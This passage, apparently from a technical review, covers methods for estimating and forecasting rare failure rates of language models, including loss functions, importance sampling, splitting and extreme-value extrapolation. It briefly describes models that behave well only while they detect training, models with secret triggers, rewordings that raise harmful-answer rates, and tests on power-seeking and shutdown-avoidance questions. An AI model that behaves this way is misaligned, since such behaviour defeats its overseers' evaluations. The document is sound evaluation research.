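Researchers who develop estimation methods can avoid the shortage of outcomes by choosing a problem small enough to solve by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often the models produced particular tokens (words or pieces of words) as their next output. They then tested estimation methods, limited to about 65,000 runs, on rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Researchers can therefore compare an estimate p directly with the measured rate q.

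Squared error is a poor choice for this comparison. A tenfold overestimate of a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a squared error a hundred million times that of a tenfold overestimate of one in a billion, so the average would reflect only the most common tokens. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura-Saito loss instead:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true rate q to the estimate p, and it is zero when they are equal. For a tenfold underestimate, q/p is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. For a tenfold overestimate, q/p is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The difference grows quickly with the error. A thousandfold underestimate has a loss of 992, compared with 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate.

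Squared error in the logarithm, (ln(p/q))², is not a proper score, though it treats overestimates and underestimates alike and Wu and Hilton report it as a check. If a forecaster thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 1 or 100 per million queries, the expected number of failures in a million queries is 50.5. The best report under squared log error is the geometric mean, 10 per million, and a developer who planned a deployment with this figure would expect only about a fifth of that number. Under the Itakura-Saito loss, the best report is 50.5 per million.

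This loss has the same weakness as the log score, since an estimate of zero makes q/p infinite. Methods that search for failing inputs return zero when they find none. Wu and Hilton avoid infinite losses by passing each method's estimates through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, with constants chosen to minimise the loss. Choosing the constants requires the true rates, which nobody has outside such a benchmark, so the scores are for adjusted estimates that the method could not have produced by itself.

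### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that accepts zeros without this correction. They start from a general result: any smooth proper score for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a weight function ω(t), which sets how much an error matters at each probability t. The expected extra penalty for stating p when the truth is q is

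B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q) ω(t) dt, taken from q to p.

The penalty for an estimate is a weighted integral of the distance from the true probability, taken over the range between the true probability and the estimate. A constant weight gives the squared error. If the weight is larger near zero, an underestimate receives a larger penalty than an overestimate of the same size.

Parulekar and Liu choose the weight

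ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

with α and ε both positive. Suppose first that ε is zero and the estimate is m times the truth. Substituting t = qu turns the integral into

B(q | mq) = q^(2−α) × ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, taken from 1 to m.

The integral depends only on the factor m, and the rarity of the event enters only through q^(2−α). Multiplying by q^(α−2) cancels this term, so a tenfold error counts the same at 1 in 100,000 as at one in a billion. The table gives the rescaled results for tenfold errors.

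| α | Matching score | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (half the Brier penalty) | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | None of the standard scores | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | None of the standard scores | 40.5 | 0.405 |

The log score row of the table shows that a tenfold overestimate receives, on average, almost five times the penalty of a tenfold underestimate, even though the score gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero probability happens. An underestimate is penalized only when the event happens, which is rare, whereas an overestimate is penalized a little each time it does not. A developer who uses the log score for forecasts of deployed failures therefore cannot assume that it favours cautious forecasts.

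The loss has three parameters:

- **α** sets the balance between under- and overestimates. They cost the same at 1.5, and underestimates cost more above it. To choose a value, a developer can decide how much worse a tenfold underestimate is than a tenfold overestimate and solve for α. A ratio of 100 gives α = 3.
- **γ** adds weight to rarer events. The full weight on each event is q^(α−2−γ), so with γ = 1 an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much for the same relative error.
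- **ε** keeps the loss finite at zero. Without it, the weight t^(−α) grows without limit as t approaches zero. With it, the weight can never exceed ε^(−α), so the integral down to zero is finite.

For α = 2, the loss for an estimate of zero is q/ε − ln(1 + q/ε). Parulekar and Liu used an ε of 3.3 × 10^(−13) in their experiments with this setting, so the loss for a zero is about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion event and about 30 million for a 1-in-100,000 event. The loss for a tenfold underestimate is 6.7. If a method often returns zero, its average loss therefore depends almost entirely on its zeros and on the chosen ε. Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of methods stayed the same across four orders of magnitude of ε, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the loss.

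### Asymmetric penalties and honest estimates

A proper score does not encourage exaggeration, even when its loss is asymmetric. The derivative of B(q | p) with respect to the estimate p is (p − q) ω(p). A forecaster who is unsure of q minimises the expected loss by setting p to the average of q, where the average derivative is zero. This holds for every α, so the forecaster who was torn between 1 and 100 failures per million should still report 50.5 per million.

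The weight q^(α−2−γ) complicates this when the forecaster is uncertain about q. Parulekar and Liu write that the weight creates no incentive to misestimate because it doesn't depend on the estimate, which is true for a forecaster who knows q exactly. Under uncertainty, the weight changes how much each possible value of q counts, and the best report becomes a weighted average. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, their suggested setting for unbiased comparisons, the best report in the example is 10 per million, the same as under squared log error. With α = 2 and γ = 1, it falls to 2 per million, so extra weight on the rarest events rewards underestimates. The distortion disappears only when γ = α − 2. For relative errors to also count equally at every rate, γ must be 0 and α must be 2, which gives the Itakura-Saito loss with a finite penalty for zeros.

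Even where the honest report remains optimal, asymmetry in the loss affects which imperfect estimator scores better. If one method always estimates a third of the true rate and another always estimates five times the true rate, their losses are 0.62 and 1.37 at α = 1.5, so the low method scores better. At α = 2 the losses are 0.90 and 0.81, and the order reverses. Parulekar and Liu found such a reversal on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where a method that systematically overestimates scored worse than a less biased one at α = 1.5 but better at α = 2.

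There is a good case for the asymmetry if a developer must pick one method and use its estimates unadjusted, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than a false alarm. But Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, and over that range the relative penalty for a tenfold underestimate rises from 100 to about 350,000. A ranking at the upper end is a poor measure of accuracy. Rewarding overestimates also hides a safety margin in the estimate. Anyone who then adds their own margin, or uses the estimate to calculate the aggregate risk of a deployment, will count the caution twice. It is clearer to compare methods by a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, report their bias separately, and apply the safety margin when deciding whether to release the model.

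The known rates of the rarest tokens are themselves uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. Raising γ gives these tokens the most weight, so chance errors in their measured rates can then make a method score better or worse relative to others.

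## How can failure probabilities too small to sample be estimated?

Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion by counting failures would take about ten billion trials, even for a rough estimate. Engineers who study structural failure and physicists who simulate particles have long had the same problem, and their methods need far fewer trials. Some methods change the sampling so that failures become common, while others break a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. But these methods require assumptions about what the failures look like or how a model comes to produce them.

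### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers draw answers from an altered sampler that fails often, and give each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered sampler gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. The original model's failure rate is

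P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is an average over answers from the altered sampler. Researchers can therefore estimate it by drawing k of these answers, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failures, and dividing by k.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the altered sampler fails 20% of the time. If it makes every failing answer more likely by the same factor, that factor is 2,000, and each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples will be failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is √(0.8/100), or about 9%. Plain sampling needs about 125 failures, and therefore about 1.25 million samples, to reach the same precision.

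### Unequal weights and missed failures

An ideal sampler would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give the rate exactly. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the failure rate, and real samplers produce some kinds of failure too often and others too rarely.

In the example above, suppose instead that 99% of the sampler's failures have a weight of 0.00025 and the other 1% have a weight of 0.02525. The average weight is still 0.0005, so the estimate remains right on average, but half of the true failure rate now comes from that 1%. With 500 samples, the relative error rises from 9% to about 50%, and it takes about 16,000 samples to bring it back to 9%.

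The error bar may not show the problem. In about 37% of runs with 500 samples, no heavily weighted failure appears. The estimate is then half the true rate, but the calculated error is again about 9% because all the observed weights are equal.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this weakness is general. Practitioners often judge that they have enough samples when the variance estimated from those samples is small. However poorly the sampler matches the original distribution, this estimate is very likely to fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the number of samples needed to the chi-square divergence between the two distributions, which is the average squared weight minus one. An estimate of this average from a run that misses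 the heaviest weights will again be too low.

A kind of failure that the sampler never produces adds nothing to the estimate, no matter how many samples the researcher draws. Importance sampling therefore requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is. Researchers can guarantee this by mixing some of the original model into the sampler, but a failure that the mixture produces once in a billion samples will almost certainly not appear in 500. An estimate from importance sampling is best read as the rate of the kinds of failure that the sampler found.

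### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton introduced the problem to language model research under the name "low probability estimation". They did so partly because a model might behave well only while it detects signs of training. A very broad distribution of test inputs would give some small probability to the inputs on which such a model misbehaves, and a good enough estimation method could detect that probability without anyone finding such an input.

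Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler. Their models had 1, 2 or 4 layers and always output the token with the highest score, so only the input was random. They used eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order, and drew each token independently. For each model and kind of input, they chose up to 256 tokens and tried to estimate how often the model would output each one. As the previous section described, they knew the true rates from 4.3 billion plain runs and allowed each method about 65,000 runs.

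Two of the methods are importance samplers that alter the inputs:

- The independent-token sampler makes tokens more frequent if they tend to raise the target token's score. It cannot take account of combinations, as when the target scores highly only if the last two input tokens match.
- The random-walk sampler changes one token at a time and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high. It can find combinations because it scores the whole input.

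Both samplers have a setting for how far they depart from the original inputs. Wu and Hilton tuned it separately for each model and kind of input, using tokens common enough for plain sampling to measure their probabilities. Both samplers return an estimate of zero if they find no inputs that produce the target.

Wu and Hilton give an example where searching for failing inputs is impractical. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives about 1 in 2^256. A model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour could pose a similar difficulty, so they also developed methods that do not rely on search.

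### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the model's activations just before the model calculates the scores of the possible output tokens. In these models, the activations from each run are a list of 512 numbers. The method splits this list into a part **a**, which lies along one direction chosen for its importance to the target token, and a remainder **b**. It then combines the **a** from every run with the **b** from every run, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimated probability is the share of synthetic runs in which the target token would have the highest score.

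The method gives the right answer if **a** and **b** are independent, but it ensures only that they are uncorrelated. For example, if **a** is a number spread evenly around zero and **b** is its square, their correlation is zero even though **a** completely determines **b**. The method also saves runs only if both parts contribute to the rare output. In an idealised case where they contribute equally, it needs about 1/√p runs for an event of probability p, compared with 1/p for plain sampling. For an event of one in 100 million, that is 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

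Wu and Hilton also tried a simple normal approximation. It fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates the probability that the gap closes. The table shows each method's average Itakura-Saito loss, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal approximation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
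| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal approximation was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about eleven times too high or nearly four times too low. Results also varied widely between kinds of input. On the 4-layer model, the random-walk sampler had a loss of 0.55 on one structured prompt and 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where a constant guess had a loss of 2.48. When Wu and Hilton gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more runs, it improved for a while but levelled off before matching the samplers, because more data could not correct its assumption of independence.

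### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event in stages. Let S be a score that measures how close a run is to failure, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K be rising thresholds, with failure at L_K. Then

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1)).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample. If 40% of cases pass each threshold, the probability after 23 stages is 0.4^23, or about 7 in 10 billion.

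Parulekar and Liu apply an adaptive version, which chooses the thresholds as it runs, to the activations of the same small models. They rank each set of activations by its margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. They start with 2,000 sets, keep the 40% with the largest margins, and copy those until there are 2,000 again. They then move the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes the margin below the current threshold, and repeat the process until the target token has the highest score.

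To make the random moves, Parulekar and Liu need a probability distribution for the activations, which they fit to about 65,000 real examples. Under ideal conditions, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under this fitted distribution, but the fitted distribution may differ from the real one in the tail. Some of the activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

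They tested how much the assumed shape of the tail matters on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With their usual choice, a Student t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail, one estimate was that low. With 3 degrees of freedom, none were. The choice made little difference on two other kinds of input, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed this problem.

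### A ranking that depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with the earlier methods at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, without using the true rates to adjust the estimates. Their loss penalises a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally at α = 1.5, and the underestimate more at α = 2.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
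|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Independent-token sampler | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk sampler | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

At α = 1.5, splitting outperforms Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the 1- and 4-layer models and roughly matches it on the 2-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better on all three because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting sometimes severely underestimates.

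Importance sampling, which performed best in Wu and Hilton's study, comes last at both settings in Parulekar and Liu's comparison. Much of the reversal is due to estimates of zero, which Parulekar and Liu's scoring penalizes very heavily and Wu and Hilton's fitted curve removed. Fitting that curve requires the true rates, which are unknown in practice, so Parulekar and Liu's comparison is closer to practical use. They also corrected an error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved that method's results.

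The advantage of splitting at α = 1.5 is less certain than it appears in the table. After the researchers removed the tokens whose true rates were least certain, splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on every model. It still did better on all three models for tokens with rates of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million, which are rare but have fairly reliable reference values.

Repeating a run is a poor check on accuracy. When Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times per token, the typical spread between runs was at most a tenth of an order of magnitude. But the errors for different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so five runs could give nearly the same estimate and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

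Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Based on the operation counts reported for the 2-layer model, one splitting estimate takes about 1/560 of the computation of 4.3 billion plain runs. But the same plain runs measure every token at once, so splitting takes about half as much computation as plain runs when all 256 tokens are estimated. Splitting is therefore most useful when a developer wants to estimate only a few particular failures.

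### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities for one fixed query at a time. None of their 313 harmful requests used tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer, adding four other small open models to the earlier figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | One answer, most probable words | At least one in 10,000 samples |
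|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the grading model. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. The error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, because even if all its harmful answers were false flags, spread evenly over the requests, its figure would imply a rate of about 2 in 100,000. Random errors at that rate could not explain the much higher figures for the Llama and Qwen models, although the grader might make more mistakes on their answers.

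Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They draw samples from a version of the same model whose internal activations they have altered to make harmful answers more common. They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, in tests on two models with 20 questions for each behaviour. Its advantage over plain sampling was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

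The 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples is much smaller than the 2,500-fold reduction in the worked example because of how the researchers checked their estimates. They compared 500 or 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 plain ones, so they could not have shown a reduction much greater than 20-fold. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so they provide a very uncertain estimate to compare against.

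Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain sample contained no harmful answers. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its measured rate will be at least ten times too high. The check therefore provides little evidence about probabilities below 1 in 10,000, though the method produces much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

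That estimate comes from a test of how much wording matters. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For the request with the estimate of 5 in a trillion, the highest estimate among the paraphrases was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. Either the tested model is extremely sensitive to wording, or the altered sampler missed the main kind of harmful answer to the original request.

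Plain sampling supports the high estimates. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each original request and 100 to its rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method can evidently find dangerous wordings, which is useful even if its smallest estimates are wrong. Developers can infer little about other wordings of a request from a low estimate for one.

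### Graders, access and longer tasks

Under importance sampling, a single grading error can greatly inflate the estimated failure rate. In the worked example, good answers make up 80% of the altered sampler's output but 99.99% of the original model's, so their average weight is about 1.25, while a real failure has a weight of 0.0005. If the grader wrongly flags one typical good answer among the 500 samples, it adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure rate. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, about a third of runs would contain at least one such error. The average bias is the same as in plain sampling, but with importance sampling a person can find most of it by reading the few flagged answers with the largest weights. Harmful answers that the grader misses are harder to find.

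The method of Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Other researchers are trying to avoid this requirement or the need for an altered sampler:

- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses Subset Simulation, an engineering method from 2001 that multiplies the conditional probabilities of increasingly severe events. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that adaptive multilevel splitting rests on the same decomposition, and criticises Wu and Hilton's importance sampling because it needs a newly tuned sampler for each behaviour.
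- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large modern models.

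These approaches avoid a mismatch between two models, but they only work if there are signs that a failure is getting closer. If a model refuses in the same words until it suddenly complies in full, every refusal gets the same score, and there is no basis for choosing which ones to pursue.

Longer tasks make importance sampling harder. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They propose extending the method to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn. If the average squared weight is 2 on each turn and the turns are independent, the average for the whole conversation reaches 1,024 after ten turns, and the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, the sampler would have to stay extremely close to the original model at nearly every step while still making the failure common.

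Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, studied an even simpler kind of failure, the output of a single token, which a developer could just filter out. Their random inputs also lack the structure of real prompts, and nobody has shown that their rankings hold for models with more than four layers. Their estimates average over inputs to a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, while those of Angell and colleagues cover the varying answers to one fixed input. A deployed model's failure rate depends on both the inputs it receives and how its answers vary, so a developer with good estimates for individual queries still needs to know how often users will send similar ones.

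## How is risk projected from a small evaluation to a large deployment?

An evaluation of 1,000 queries will probably not include the most dangerous of the next million. As Jones and colleagues point out, a deliberate search for dangerous queries may find some that are too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others that users will send. They instead measure how close each evaluation query comes to causing a failure, estimate how fast the highest measurements rise as the sample grows, and extrapolate that trend to the size of the deployment. The method uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

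### Extreme value theory

The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem describes the largest of many independent draws, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, its limit is one of three types, Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The type depends on the tail of the original distribution.

A related result covers every value above a high threshold u. Under broad conditions, the amount by which these values exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

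P(Y > u + y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

| Type | Example shape | Tail | Excess above σ | Above 5σ | Above 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | ξ = −0.5 | Stops at a hard limit | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | Falls exponentially | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
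| Fréchet | ξ = 0.5 | Falls as a power law | 44% | 8% | 2.8% |

The three tails look much alike just above the threshold, where most of the data lie, but at 10σ the last two differ by a factor of about 600. A forecaster therefore needs a good estimate of ξ. A high threshold leaves few values to estimate it from. A lower threshold leaves more, but the Pareto formula may not describe them accurately (*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, 2026).

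*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates go wrong. Zhou scored the toxicity of language models' answers and fitted the Pareto formula to the top 5% of scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. He calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 values above the threshold for each model.

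The extrapolated risk also depends on the scale chosen for the risk score. When Zhou measured toxicity as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, his four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. After he converted the probabilities to log-odds and fitted only the top 1%, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel type.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues choose a scale on which they expect an exponential tail. Their method has five steps:

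1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query, by repeated sampling or a more efficient method such as importance sampling.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, while 1% has −1.5 and 99% has 4.6.
3. Rank the scores. With m queries, treat the i-th highest score as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed.
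4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. S is the share of queries with scores above ψ, and the slope a is negative.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives Q = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back into a probability, e^(−e^(−Q)).

The original paper reverses the sign of b in the formula for Q. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct formula.

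The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method projects that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by a third of its current value.

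| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Here a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. If the sign of b were reversed, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

The straight line is an assumption, because the theorem allows three types of limit and Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel type by analogy. A language model's loss (the average of −ln p for the correct text) tends to fall as a power of the amount of training. Taking the worst of more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it does not show that real queries follow it.

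A Gumbel limit would not guarantee a straight tail either. The normal distribution has a Gumbel limit, but the logarithm of its tail probability bends steadily downwards. A line through its 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels would put the one-in-a-billion level at 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the true level is 6.0. The line also implies that the worst query's failure probability approaches 100% as the deployment grows. If no query could make the model fail more than 5% of the time, the forecast would eventually be too high.

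### Three kinds of risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries, which step 5 gives directly. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold. To calculate it, they start from the threshold and solve for the share of queries that exceed it. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would have a probability above 10%.

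For aggregate risk, they draw an elicitation probability for each of the n queries, using the evaluation data for ordinary queries and the line for rarer ones, and then calculate

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In the example, the top 1% of queries alone bring the average elicitation probability over all queries to about 1.3 in a million. At that average, a deployment of 100,000 queries would have a 12% chance of at least one failure, and a deployment of a million would have a 73% chance. Worst-query risk is much lower at both sizes because it counts only the riskiest query, while the chance of at least one failure also includes many queries with small probabilities. An evaluation that took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would show a failure about 0.13% of the time.

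### Tests against a normal curve

Jones and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores. They call this baseline log-normal because normally distributed scores imply a log-normal distribution for −ln p. A statistician might use this fit by default, so the comparison tests whether a near-normal assumption is good enough for forecasting rare failures.

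The main tests used requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, which the researchers divided into small evaluation sets and larger deployment sets. They forecast the behaviour of four Anthropic models, two of them without safety training. For most tests, they counted only one fixed harmful sentence as a failure, because they could compute its probability in a single run of the model. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word in that sentence.

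The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Behaviour frequency | 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Across all evaluation sizes, the average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 240) for the baseline. More data improved the Gumbel-tail method considerably but barely helped the baseline, as one would expect if the baseline has the wrong shape.

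The errors differ most for behaviour frequency, because a modest error in the worst query's probability becomes a much larger error in the number of queries that bad. In the worked example, a normal curve through the same two points gives the top 1-in-100,000 query a probability of 0.7%, fairly close to the straight line's 1.7%. But the normal curve implies that only one query in 170 million has a probability above 10%, compared with one in 2.6 million under the straight line.

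The baseline also tends to err in the dangerous direction. It underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method would have underestimated half the time. But even a forecaster who knew the true 1-in-n level exactly would have underestimated the worst query in 63% of cases, because n queries have a 63% chance of including at least one above that level. The Gumbel-tail method therefore underestimated less often, relative to a forecaster with exact knowledge, than the comparison with half suggests.

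Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this upward bias to the third step of the method. The highest of 1,000 scores is about a 1-in-1,800 score when averaged on a logarithmic scale, but the method treats it as a 1-in-1,001 score. This makes the risk seem to grow faster with the number of queries than it does. Other ways of assigning the ranks would remove this bias but not the random error.

A second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. On single questions, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the baseline. For behaviour frequency, the average errors were 1.05 and 4.10 orders of magnitude, respectively. When the researchers combined each system prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods forecast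 the worst case about equally well, perhaps because combined scores are closer to a normal distribution.

These results are strong evidence against fitting a normal curve to all the scores and relying on its tail. They are weaker evidence for the straight line, because the two methods differ in the data they use as well as the shape they assume. The straight line is fitted to only the ten highest scores, while the normal curve is fitted to all of them. A normal tail fitted to the ten highest scores might have done much better than the baseline, but Jones and colleagues did not report testing one.

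### How accurate are the forecasts?

A forecast can beat the baseline and still be inaccurate. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. Most forecasts were fairly good, but a large minority were useless, and a developer could not have told which were which.

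The researchers also used the forecasts to predict which of two models, one cheap and one expensive, would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

One test used a more realistic definition of failure, counting an answer as a failure if it contained a key piece of harmful information. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they used the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast, with no extrapolation. But many of the worst queries had large probabilities, and a forecast of 30% can't be too low by more than a factor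 of 3.3. The small error therefore doesn't show that the method would do as well on failures with tiny probabilities.

In a different test on unseen queries, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrased requests described earlier to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. If a share F of evaluation queries have probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. They report that this formula reliably predicted the results in the deployment set across a range of thresholds.

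The test supports using the researchers' per-query estimates to describe a population of queries, but it provides little evidence about long extrapolation. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the researchers did not fit a Gumbel tail, so for any threshold above the highest evaluation score, F is 1 and the forecast is zero. The "unseen" queries were also not entirely new, because practically every request in the deployment set had already appeared in the evaluation set with different wording. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all of them landed in the deployment set was about one in 7,500.

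### Ten points and a long line

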